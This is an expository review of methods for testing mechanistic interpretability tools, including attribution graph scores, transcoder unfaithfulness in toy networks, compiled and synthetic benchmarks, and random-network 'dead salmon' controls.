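In a graph with a single feature, the output might get 90% of its input from the feature and 10% from an error node, while the feature gets half of its input from the prompt and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The completeness score weights the output by 1 and the feature by 0.9, so it is (1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) / 1.9, or about 0.71. It is higher because it counts all of the output's input from the feature as explained, even though half of the feature's own input comes from an error node.

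The 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". Ameisen and colleagues give the scores for two graphs of this prompt. One uses *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs, and the other uses ordinary transcoders, which each cover one layer:

| Graph | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoders | 0.61 | 0.80 |
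| Ordinary transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The completeness scores are nearly equal because each step is about as well explained in both graphs. But ordinary transcoders tend to produce longer chains of features, and each extra link is another point where an error node can enter the chain. If features supply 80% of the input at each step, a two-step chain keeps 64% of the influence and a four-step chain keeps 41%.

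Two influences that cancel each other out both count towards a completeness score, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that the features account for 80% of the answer. The score also describes a graph that few people would read in full. Researchers prune the graphs, and in one example, cutting the number of nodes from 236 to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. The diagrams in the paper are simplified further by merging features into labelled groups. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams, partly because they had deliberately left out dull but necessary features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses versions of the scores that count only the features that someone has put into a group, so they come closer to measuring the diagram that a reader sees.

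Sometimes most of the nodes in part of a graph are error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, in a prompt scrambled with misspellings and irregular capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what caused the refusal. The prompt was unlike most of the text used to train the transcoders, which probably made large errors more likely. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the group wrote that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried.

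Researchers can partly study what error nodes contain. *Sparse feature circuits*, a similar technique based on autoencoders, also include these nodes, and *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report of preliminary results, examines one such circuit in Gemma 2 2B. The model has to choose a verb to follow a phrase like "The girls that the assistants hate", and the verb must agree with "girls". Removing the errors in the running activations damaged the circuit far more than removing those in the attention and MLP outputs. When the investigators replaced an error with the corresponding one from a sentence that needed the other verb form, the model shifted towards that form. The error therefore seems to have carried information about the subject that the features at that point had not captured.

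The investigators suspected that the errors contained intermediate steps in the computation of later features. A reader suggested that later layers might instead fail because removing the errors gives them unfamiliar input. This would explain the damage, but not why an error from another sentence would make that sentence's verb more likely. When one of the investigators raised this objection, the reader agreed that it weakened the idea but thought both explanations could still be partly right.

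### Features just below the cutoff

Two autoencoders can have equally large errors and still yield different accounts of the network. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained autoencoders on two neighbouring layers of a small language model, Pythia-70M, eight times. Six runs started from different random settings. The other two started from the same settings but were trained on the data in different orders. The fraction of variance unexplained ranged from 10.90% to 10.94% at the first layer and from 15.5% to 15.6% at the second. Judging by reconstruction error alone, a researcher would have had no reason to prefer one run to another.

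These autoencoders score every feature, keep the 32 highest positive scores and set the rest to zero. Li built graphs of how first-layer features influence second-layer features, then tried to rebuild one run's graph from another's by writing each feature as a combination of the other run's features. Using all of the other run's features, Li could reconstruct 85% of the connections among the first run's active features, measured by squared strength. The figure fell to 47% when the other run's graph included only its active features, as attribution graphs normally do.

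Most of the missing connections belonged to features that had narrowly missed the cutoff. Restoring the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%. The runs had therefore learned much of the same structure, but small differences in scores determined which part appeared in each graph. A researcher with only one autoencoder would see that a feature was absent and could easily mistake its absence for a fact about the network.

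The cutoff also affects the result of an intervention. Suppose an autoencoder keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and three features have scores of 3.00, 1.01 and 1.00. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.02, that feature drops from 1.01 to zero and the third rises from zero to 1.00. The activation has barely changed, so the reconstruction error must change by almost as much as the reconstruction does, in the opposite direction.

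Across five pairs of public autoencoders with a cutoff of this kind, removing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. A standard attribution graph assumes that the same features stay active. On one of the Pythia-70M pairs, its predictions of the changes in the next layer's features had a median error of 74% of the true change. Li reduced the error to 12% by predicting the new scores and applying the cutoff again.

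The better feature predictions made forecasts of the network's output worse. Li tested this on the choice between two verb forms by writing the predicted features back into the network and leaving the reconstruction error at its value from before the intervention. The standard graph's forecasts were off by 0.146 logits on average and the improved graph's by 0.285, while predicting no change would have been off by 0.237. The improved graph correctly predicted the jumps at the cutoff, but in the real network the reconstruction error also changes and cancels much of their effect. Because the test held the error fixed, the forecasts missed this cancellation.

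Attribution graphs like those of Ameisen and colleagues also treat the error as a constant when researchers use them to predict an intervention's effects. Li's test covers one task in a very small model, so it doesn't show how much this matters for the larger transcoders Ameisen and colleagues use. In Li's experiments, the sharp cutoff seems to cause the problem. Features that became active or inactive accounted for 73% to 84% of the change in autoencoders with a sharp cutoff, but only about 5% in a public autoencoder that lets features fade smoothly to zero.

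### Small errors and wrong explanations

An explanation with a small reconstruction error can still leave out an important part of the computation, as in the two-number example. Measuring how the error affects the network's output helps, but an average over ordinary text can hide a feature that matters on only a few inputs.

A pattern in the error shows that something is missing but not what it is. Linear error could come from features the autoencoder hasn't learned, or from whole groups of directions that its training doesn't favour. The error can also depend on how researchers read the information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two rarely active features that share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a simple nonlinear decoder can recover both almost perfectly, but every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's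 variance unexplained. A researcher who had only the linear decoder might conclude that the network hardly represented the features.

The reconstruction error also covers only what researchers trained the tool to reconstruct. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained an autoencoder on the average activation over each turn of a conversation. Its squared error was 9.7% of the squared size of those averages. On the activations of individual tokens it was 180%, worse than the 100% it would get by always outputting zero. The researchers deliberately discarded token-level detail because they wanted features that describe a whole turn, and they reported both figures. Someone who saw only the 9.7% could not tell that this detail was missing.

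An explanation can leave no error and still be wrong, because a transcoder may match a network's outputs using a different computation. Similarly, an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well using the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four types of autoencoder on them. One type recovered nearly all of the features, while another also reconstructed the activations well but recovered only three of them.

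## Do the tools recover mechanisms that are known in advance?

Korznikov and colleagues generated the activations themselves, so they could count the features their autoencoders had missed. Researchers can test other tools in the same way. They take a network whose mechanism they know, usually because they built it in, apply the tool as if they didn't know it, and check the tool's explanation against the known mechanism for any errors.

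According to Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic's interpretability team, transcoders need this kind of calibration more than autoencoders do. Olah writes that researchers, himself included, underappreciated how much changed in 2024 when they moved from modelling representations to modelling computation. An autoencoder describes what an activation contains. That description is valid if each feature stands for one concept and the features together account for the activation, even if they are awkward for studying the computation. (Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest that autoencoders often fail to meet these conditions.) A transcoder describes how a layer computes its output. Even with readable features and small errors, it may use a different computation from the layer's, in which case it may go wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

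### A transcoder that memorises

Olah's example is a network that takes a list of numbers and outputs their absolute values. It uses two neurons for each number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so if xᵢ is −0.5, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.5. Olah trained transcoders on lists in which each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1, and the transcoders recovered these neurons almost exactly.

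Olah then made one particular list keep coming up in the training data:

p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...)

When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

Suppose training sets the constant λ to 1 and the constant b to 2. On p, the feature's strength is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, so it correctly writes 1 to each of the first three outputs. On a list whose only nonzero number is a 1, its strength is 0. The transcoder's ordinary features for x₁, x₂ and x₃ had shifted so that they no longer responded to p.

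The network does nothing special with p. The transcoder memorised it because training favours sparsity, and memorising p let the transcoder use one active feature instead of three. Olah found that memorisation depended on how often p recurred multiplied by how strongly training favoured sparsity. Real text is full of repeated passages, and language models probably do memorise some of them. A researcher who finds a transcoder feature for a famous quotation therefore can't tell from the feature alone whether the network memorised the quotation or only the transcoder did.

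The network and the memorising feature give the same output on p, but they respond differently to small changes in p. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the network's first output rises by 0.1 and the other two stay the same. The memorising feature, with λ = 1, raises all three outputs by 0.1. A layer's *Jacobian* is the table of these sensitivities, with one entry for each pair of input and output. For the first three numbers, the network's Jacobian at p has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorising feature's is all ones.

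Olah therefore tried *Jacobian matching*, which adds a penalty to the transcoder's training:

‖J_network − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating whole Jacobians for a large layer takes a lot of computation. A more efficient method multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector v and penalises ‖J_network v − J_transcoder v‖², which is equivalent on average, apart from a constant factor. With v = (1, 0, 0), the products in our example are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), so the penalty is 2. When Olah trained the transcoder this way, the memorising feature disappeared, but the features for the first three numbers stayed slightly distorted.

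The remedy has drawbacks. A transcoder can learn spurious features, with large weights and high thresholds, that adjust the Jacobian. These features are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty, but their activations change steeply with the input. Olah reduced this problem with a sparsity penalty that comes closer to counting active features. A perfect match may also be undesirable. Olah believes that real networks spread each feature over several neurons, which also help to represent other features. If a network spreads one active feature over ten neurons, its Jacobian should contain one large component for that feature and nine small ones caused by the sharing. A transcoder that matched all ten components would copy interference as if it were part of the mechanism.

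Olah separates complaints about transcoders' mechanistic faithfulness from complaints about their *simplicity*, meaning whether they describe the network's mechanisms in the cleanest way. For example, a network might represent a quantity along a curve, and a transcoder might approximate the curve accurately with many separate features. Researchers would have more to read but could still learn true things from it, so Olah worries more about faithfulness. The memorising feature also shows that simplicity is a poor guide to faithfulness, because the account of p with one active feature is simpler than the true account with three.

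### A transcoder that skips a step

An ordinary transcoder can differ only so much from the model's own mechanism, because it replaces a single layer and has to reproduce that layer's output. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same contents in memory after every operation, which would probably make them the same algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders can differ more, because their features can write directly to later layers' outputs and reproduce them without using anything the earlier layers computed.

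A small research team tested whether this happens. They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs are +1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

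i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then e and h are both 1, f and g are 0, and i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, so the answer is "true". If d changes to −1, then c and d are equal, so h falls to 0 and i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

The team trained ordinary and cross-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the network perfectly. The ordinary transcoders recovered the two steps, with the second layer's features reading only from e, f, g and h. The cross-layer transcoder in effect learned a lookup table, using eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of these features each activated on one of the four inputs whose answer is "true", and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected cases where one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

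One entry in such a table could be

ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3)

This feature is 1 for the input above and 0 for the other 15, because changing any of the four inputs lowers the sum by at least 2. A feature like this can write 1 to e, h and i in one step.

Researchers can expose the difference by cutting the connection between the layers, so that the second layer receives zeros in place of e, f, g and h. In the network, i then becomes ReLU(−1) = 0 for every input, and the answer is always "false". If the transcoder's account were right, the second layer would never use those values, and cutting the connection would not change the answers.

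The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. On the input above, an explanation that follows the real steps needs at least one active feature in each layer, but the lookup table needs only one in total. Some training methods limit only the number of active features, so letting that feature write to another layer doesn't count toward the limit. Others penalize the size of a feature's output weights, but measure that size over all layers together. A feature with weights of size 1 into each of n layers then has a penalty of √n. For two layers that is 1.41, compared with 2 for two separate features, and for nine layers it is 3 instead of 9.

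Nobody knows the true mechanisms of real language models, so the team could look only for indirect signs of the same shortcut. They trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small with otherwise matching methods. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The team also used existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B to make attribution graphs for several dozen prompts. In the cross-layer graphs, nearly all of the contribution to the answer came from features in the first two layers, while every layer contributed a comparable amount in the ordinary ones.

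Both results fit the team's theory, but we'd also expect them to some extent from a faithful cross-layer transcoder. Anthropic designed these transcoders to represent a concept once, even if the network repeats it in many layers, so we'd expect more features to start early. In the Gemma 2 comparison, the two kinds of transcoder also came from different groups, and differences in training could have affected the result.

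Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT License, a standard software licence, and completes the prompt "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The graph from ordinary transcoders includes features for lists of present-tense verbs, which work together with features for forms of the word "sell". The verb-list features are not specific to the licence, since they were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. When the team pushed the model's activations against these features, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The results were similar for a licence the team had invented.

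The team found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, which suggested that the network looks up the next word from the preceding ones. A researcher using that graph would conclude that the network had memorised the passage without using any general knowledge of grammar. The steering results are evidence against this conclusion, but they don't rule it out. The team acknowledged that the network might use a lookup table here, and that the intermediate steps might be artifacts of the ordinary transcoders.

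One reader of the study pointed out that a single layer could compute the whole Boolean function, and asked whether missing the second step mattered. The team replied that their network does use two steps, and that researchers use transcoders to find out how a network solves a task.

Another reader wanted to see inputs on which the transcoder gives the wrong answer, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the network gives e = 2 and i = 1. A table of four entries like the one above gives 0, because none of the entries is active. The team liked the idea but did not want to define faithfulness by such tests, since two different methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers. The reader cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. That standard is reasonable for someone who only needs to predict outputs,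 but it would not be enough for someone who plans to modify the network, as cutting the connection shows.

A third reader had already tried the remedy the team considered most promising, which penalises a feature's weights into each layer separately. In cross-layer transcoders for the language model Qwen 3, it barely changed how active features were distributed across layers. The √n discount may therefore matter less than the team thought. Even without it, the transcoder can reduce its penalty by recognising an input once instead of following every step.

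Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer graph for the "telephone" prompt had a higher replacement score than the ordinary one, partly because its chains were shorter. But a transcoder that skips real steps also produces shorter chains, so some of the higher score could come from unfaithfulness.

### Networks compiled from programs

These small examples show that a tool can fail in a particular way, but comparing tools requires many networks with known mechanisms. One way to get them is to compile them from programs. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2. Programmers write in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to what attention heads and MLPs can do.

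One program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". On the input "xacx", an MLP marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Because the compiler set all the weights, researchers know which component does what and can check whether a tool identifies it.

Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and give every variable its own dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compression that fit the variables into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network needed only 6 dimensions, down from 14, to perform about as well as before.

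Lindner and colleagues also compressed a network that sorts numbers. The original network counts how many numbers are smaller than each one, which gives its position in the sorted list, and then moves it there. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, even though training had penalised differences in every layer's output. It seemed to store each position as a single number, whereas the original used a separate dimension for each possible position. The researchers could therefore no longer treat the original program as an exact description of the compressed network.

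In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks that still contain a known circuit. They extended a method that trains a network to match a program under interchange interventions. The original method never swaps parts of the network that correspond to nothing in the program. If the program computes A and the network computes A + B − C, with B and C always equal, the network passes. Gupta and colleagues' stricter version also swaps parts like B and C and penalises any change in the output.

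The result was 86 small networks with weights distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks. Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit-discovery methods on 16 of them. ACDC, which tests connections by intervention, did better than subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, had shown no clear difference between the two. The gradient-based method EAP did poorly, but its variant EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Geng and colleagues later used the 86 networks to check their ranking of circuits.

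The networks are imperfect standards because parts outside the circuit can still contribute a constant to the output. Strict training only prevents those parts from varying in ways that affect it. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with averages, only the parts in the circuit affected the output, but when they used zeros, other parts did too. They suggest that the supposed circuits may not be entirely correct, or that this may be another case where replacing activations with zeros is unreliable.

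*InterpBench* tests whether a tool can find a circuit. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 84 of the same networks to test whether AI agents can work out what each part of a circuit does. They labelled each of 163 components with one of five roles and a short description. The agents then received each circuit, ran their own experiments on it and tried to explain it.

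The best agent chose the right role 79% of the time, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. The agents' written descriptions were less accurate, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1, where a partly correct description earned half a point. The stronger agents usually began with hypotheses that fitted their observations and more often failed later, for example because they planned an incomplete test or their code didn't run. Khan and colleagues left out the indirect object circuit because the agents might have remembered the published explanation.

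*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds more networks and programs to the collection, because the original set was too small to train a circuit-finding tool on some networks and test it on others.

### Artificial activations

To test autoencoders, researchers can build activations directly from known features instead of taking them from a network. Korznikov and colleagues did this first with equally common features, then more realistically, with some features thousands of times rarer than others. In the second test, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but the best recovered only 43% of the features and the other three 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. A researcher who relied on such an autoencoder would have a fairly good reconstruction and almost no sign that the rare features existed.

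*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses still more realistic artificial features. Its standard test fits 16,384 features into 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". When each learned feature was used to detect the known feature it matched best, the top autoencoders reached an F1 score of about 0.88. F1 combines missed detections and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels scored 0.97, so the activations contained enough information for a higher score.

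One type, the matching pursuit autoencoder, reconstructed activations best but was among the worst at finding the true features. It selects features one at a time, choosing whichever best fits what remains of the activation. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, its reconstructions improved while its features became less accurate. It was apparently using the accidental overlap between features to reduce its error. They could see this only because they knew the true features and could vary the overlap while holding everything else fixed.

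All the autoencoders in the standard test had 4,096 features, a quarter of the true number, so none could have found every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this number because they expect real language models to have more features than any autoencoder does. The test therefore measures how well autoencoders perform with too few features, and some of the errors would presumably disappear if they had more.

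### Intermediate steps in real language models

Researchers can't be sure what mechanism a trained language model uses, but for some questions they can make a good guess at an intermediate step. To complete "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", a model probably has to identify Mars. If a tool for reading activations never shows "Mars", the tool may be missing something.

Researchers have used such prompts to improve the *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens turns an activation partway through a network into a list of words that it disposes the network to say, now or later in the text. It replaces all the remaining layers with a single table of average sensitivities:

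J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(intermediate)

Here h(intermediate) is the activation at one word, and h(final) is the final layer's activation at that word or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J and then apply the network's usual last step, which gives a score for every token.

The lens is an idealization because it treats the layers as a fixed linear map, although their real effect depends on the context. It also averages over prompts, which is meant to separate a general disposition to say a word from the way the network is using the concept in one prompt. The original paper reports that its qualitative results survived several changes to the method, such as freezing the attention patterns or averaging over a different number of prompts, but it also calls the lens an imperfect tool.

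In roughly the first third of a network, the lens mostly produced meaningless words. Anthropic's paper concluded that coherent content emerges only after these early layers. *R-lens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, offers evidence that the meaningless words were partly caused by the lens itself. The post changes the backward calculation through the layers, for instance by treating normalisation factors as constants, so that errors build up less. On the word "sushi" in "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the revised lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, whereas the original first showed it at layer 14.

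The post's main test used five kinds of prompt with an expected intermediate word and counted how often that word appeared among the lens's top ten. The revised lens did better on all but the smallest models. Removing its directions for the intermediate words also usually reduced the models' accuracy more than removing the original lens's directions. The revised lens treats the normalisation factors as constants, as attribution graphs do, although they are not constant in the network. This simplification seems to make the lens more accurate, probably because it removes a source of larger errors.

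In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described another revision, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. The original lens gives every starting position equal weight in the average, but some positions produce very noisy sensitivities, and a few extreme values can corrupt the average. For example, if an entry in the table is 1 at 99 positions and −200 at one, the average is about −1, which has the wrong sign for 99% of positions.

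Ayonrinde and Lindsey grouped similar activations at each layer, calculated a separate table for each group, and combined the tables using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discarded the groups that gave poor readings. The resulting J++ lens still uses a single table per layer, but it showed expected intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. Because it also includes the change from *R-lens* and a filter for irrelevant words, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new weighting.

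The expected words are weaker evidence than a compiled program. A network might have learned to go straight from "the planet fourth from the Sun" to "red" without representing Mars, and a lens that didn't show "Mars" would then be right. Choosing the lens that shows the expected word most often could also favour one that shows it even when the network doesn't represent it. The removal experiments in *R-lens* help because they test whether the network's answer depends on the directions the lens identifies.

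### Are built-in mechanisms too tidy?

The main objection to all these tests is that mechanisms designed by people may be neater than those that networks learn. For example, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for the indirect object task has 26 attention heads, including backups and heads that lower the right answer's score. *InterpBench* contains a network trained to solve the same task with a simplified circuit of three parts, which detect the repeated name, pass this information on, and promote the other names. A tool that recovers these three parts correctly might still miss the backups in GPT-2 small.

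For this reason, Lindner and colleagues describe tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that a method which can't find the right circuit in their small networks won't give faithful results on large ones. This inference is usually sensible, but an artificial network can also be harder for a tool than a real one. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because of the strict training, and thought this might explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. If so, those methods could do better on ordinary networks.

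The lookup table may be another failure that is easier to produce in a toy model. A table for four true-or-false inputs needs to cover only 16 cases, but one for 20 inputs would need to cover more than a million, and following the real steps might then take fewer features. The study makes a similar point about its limits. The test shows that cross-layer transcoders can skip a step and that their training can reward this, but it doesn't show how often they do so in a large language model.

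Researchers can make test networks messier, but they may then lose track of the mechanism, as Lindner and colleagues did with their sorting network. It is safer to add one complication at a time and record the correct answer, as Olah did with the repeated list and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did with overlapping features. This works only for complications that somebody has thought of, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the most important limitation is that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns". They also had to guess how many features to include and how strongly to correlate them, and they assume that every feature is a linear direction, which may be false of some concepts in real networks.

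## Would the same explanation fit an untrained network?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. It tested thousands of small volumes of the brain separately and did not correct for the number of tests. If 10,000 volumes contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of passing the test, about 500 will pass.

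The neuroscientists could tell that the analysis was wrong before they knew why, because the fish was dead. Interpretability researchers can get a similar control by running their tools on a network with random weights. If a tool finds as much structure there as in a trained network, the structure probably comes from the tool or the data rather than from what the network learned. Unlike tests on built-in mechanisms, this control doesn't require researchers to guess in advance which assumption is wrong.

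*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a small experiment on a version of BERT with random weights. The team ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Some directions in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these correlations, as it does for the apparent brain activity in a scan of a dead salmon. Other results from random networks are harder to dismiss because they are far above chance.

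### Explanations as fitted models

The same paper treats an explanation as a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that researchers fit to a network as a statistician fits a line to points. They first have to choose which questions it should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. In an interchange intervention test, for example, each question is what the network will output after a particular swap. The possible explanations are different ways of matching an algorithm's values to parts of the activations. The error is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

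The quality of an explanation e is then its average error:

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Here q is a question drawn from the chosen set, and D is the chosen measure of error. In the interchange example, L(e) is 1 minus the interchange intervention accuracy. Probe accuracy and circuit faithfulness fit the same scheme with other choices. (A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property off a network's activations.)

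A statistician can fit a line even to points that form a circle, and a sparse autoencoder will return features for any activations. The team therefore recommends reporting the error that remains after fitting. If even the best explanation of the chosen form has a large error, an assumption built into that form is probably false. A small error is less informative, because several incompatible explanations may fit equally well.

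The team also wants researchers to state their three choices, so that readers can see, for instance, that a method considered only linear features. This would reveal many inherited assumptions, but researchers can state only the choices they know they have made. The comparison with random networks doesn't depend on researchers knowing their choices.

### A test against random networks

To make the comparison, researchers first choose a score T, such as a probe's accuracy, and compute it for the trained network. They then randomise the weights B times, repeat the whole analysis on each random network, and calculate

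p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold, however few random networks there are. Twenty are enough to reach the usual 5% threshold, since the smallest possible p is then 1/21, or about 0.048. The control therefore takes fairly little compute, and researchers don't have to train another large model.

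*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three trials of this test, each with 100 random networks. In the first, probes predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained BERT from the random networks at any layer. A probe that beats guessing is therefore not evidence that BERT learned about sentiment. A random network still gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different activations, so the probe itself can learn which words are favourable. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers.

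In the second trial, probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Only the probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks, and they beat them by a much smaller margin than they beat always guessing the most common answer.

The third trial used a small language model, Pythia-160M, and probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The team randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the network first represents each token. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and after passing through all the random layers they still accounted for 38%. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones. By the last layers this advantage was about 25 standard deviations, so the network does learn something about geography beyond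 its embeddings, but that number is large partly because the random networks differed so little from one another.

If the team had also randomised the embeddings, the baseline would have excluded any geographic information they contain, and the team would have credited that information to the layers. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, rotate the activations at random, or use a partly trained network. Each comparison tests something different, so the team asks researchers to report which one they used.

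This test is harder to apply to circuits, because a random network can't sensibly complete "John gave a bottle of milk to ..." and so has no relevant behaviour to explain. Shi and colleagues instead compared published circuits with random circuits inside the same trained network. The paper calls this the closest existing example of the testing it recommends.

A low p shows only that the method scores higher on the trained network than on random ones. The explanation could still be wrong, since training changes activations in many ways and any of them might raise the score. The control is therefore more useful for catching empty results than for confirming an explanation. The team also exempts exploratory work, where researchers are looking for hypotheses and not yet claiming that any are true.

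### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Such controls predate the current tools. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. They randomised the network's weights and found that the maps could still look plausible. A map that only traced the outlines of objects would look sensible whatever the network had learned. Around the same time, other researchers found that probes could recover linguistic information from randomised networks with surprisingly high accuracy.

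Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the control to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and rated the features' interpretability with the usual automated methods. The features scored about as well as those from trained transformers.

A later revision of *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) adds the caveat that features from random networks tended to respond to one specific token, whereas autoencoders for the middle and later layers of trained networks also find more abstract features. A feature that responds only to "coffee" is easy to label and score, so it can raise the average as much as a feature for a difficult concept.

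Such features aren't necessarily artifacts. A random layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so much of the original activation survives, and the same token produces similar activations wherever it appears. An autoencoder that finds a "coffee" feature in a random network has therefore described that network's activations correctly. The mistake would be to conclude that the network had learned about coffee. An experiment in the revised paper supports this reading. It compared autoencoders trained on an ordinary Pythia-70M with autoencoders trained on a randomised copy, using 100 million tokens of text and 32 active features at a time for both. Their features overlapped slightly, which suggests that some of them come from the text itself.

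*Dead Salmons* makes the same point about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so the layers that failed the test still contain it. The important question is how much a trained network adds. The paper also suggests testing properties that researchers can't read directly from the tokens. A feature that separates river banks from savings banks would be a better candidate than one for "coffee", because both kinds of bank share the same token. Even then, a random attention head mixes in some of the neighbouring words, so the comparison would still need a random baseline.

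Researchers can also leave the network trained and randomise part of the tool. Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of their autoencoders at random values, and these autoencoders scored almost as well for interpretability as fully trained ones. When the researchers used several features together to classify text, the partly random autoencoders trailed the fully trained ones by 3% to 8%. The network itself had learned a great deal, so it may still have meaningful features, but the results show that an autoencoder can score well without learning what those features are.

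### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

Intervention tests can also have this problem, even though they check what a network does with its activations as well as what the activations contain. To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, researchers have to decide where in the network to look for the algorithm's values. They do this with an *alignment map*, which reversibly rewrites a layer's activation as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for a value in the algorithm. To swap that value, researchers apply the map, replace those numbers with the ones from another input, and reverse the map. The rotations that Geiger and colleagues used in 2023 are linear alignment maps.

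Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the maps, a network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- It is possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as it is for texts and digital images.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
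- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Only the last of these concerns what the network has learned, and none concerns how it reaches its answers. Sutter and colleagues prove the second for transformers with random weights, assuming exact arithmetic. The third can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that it usually holds in practice.

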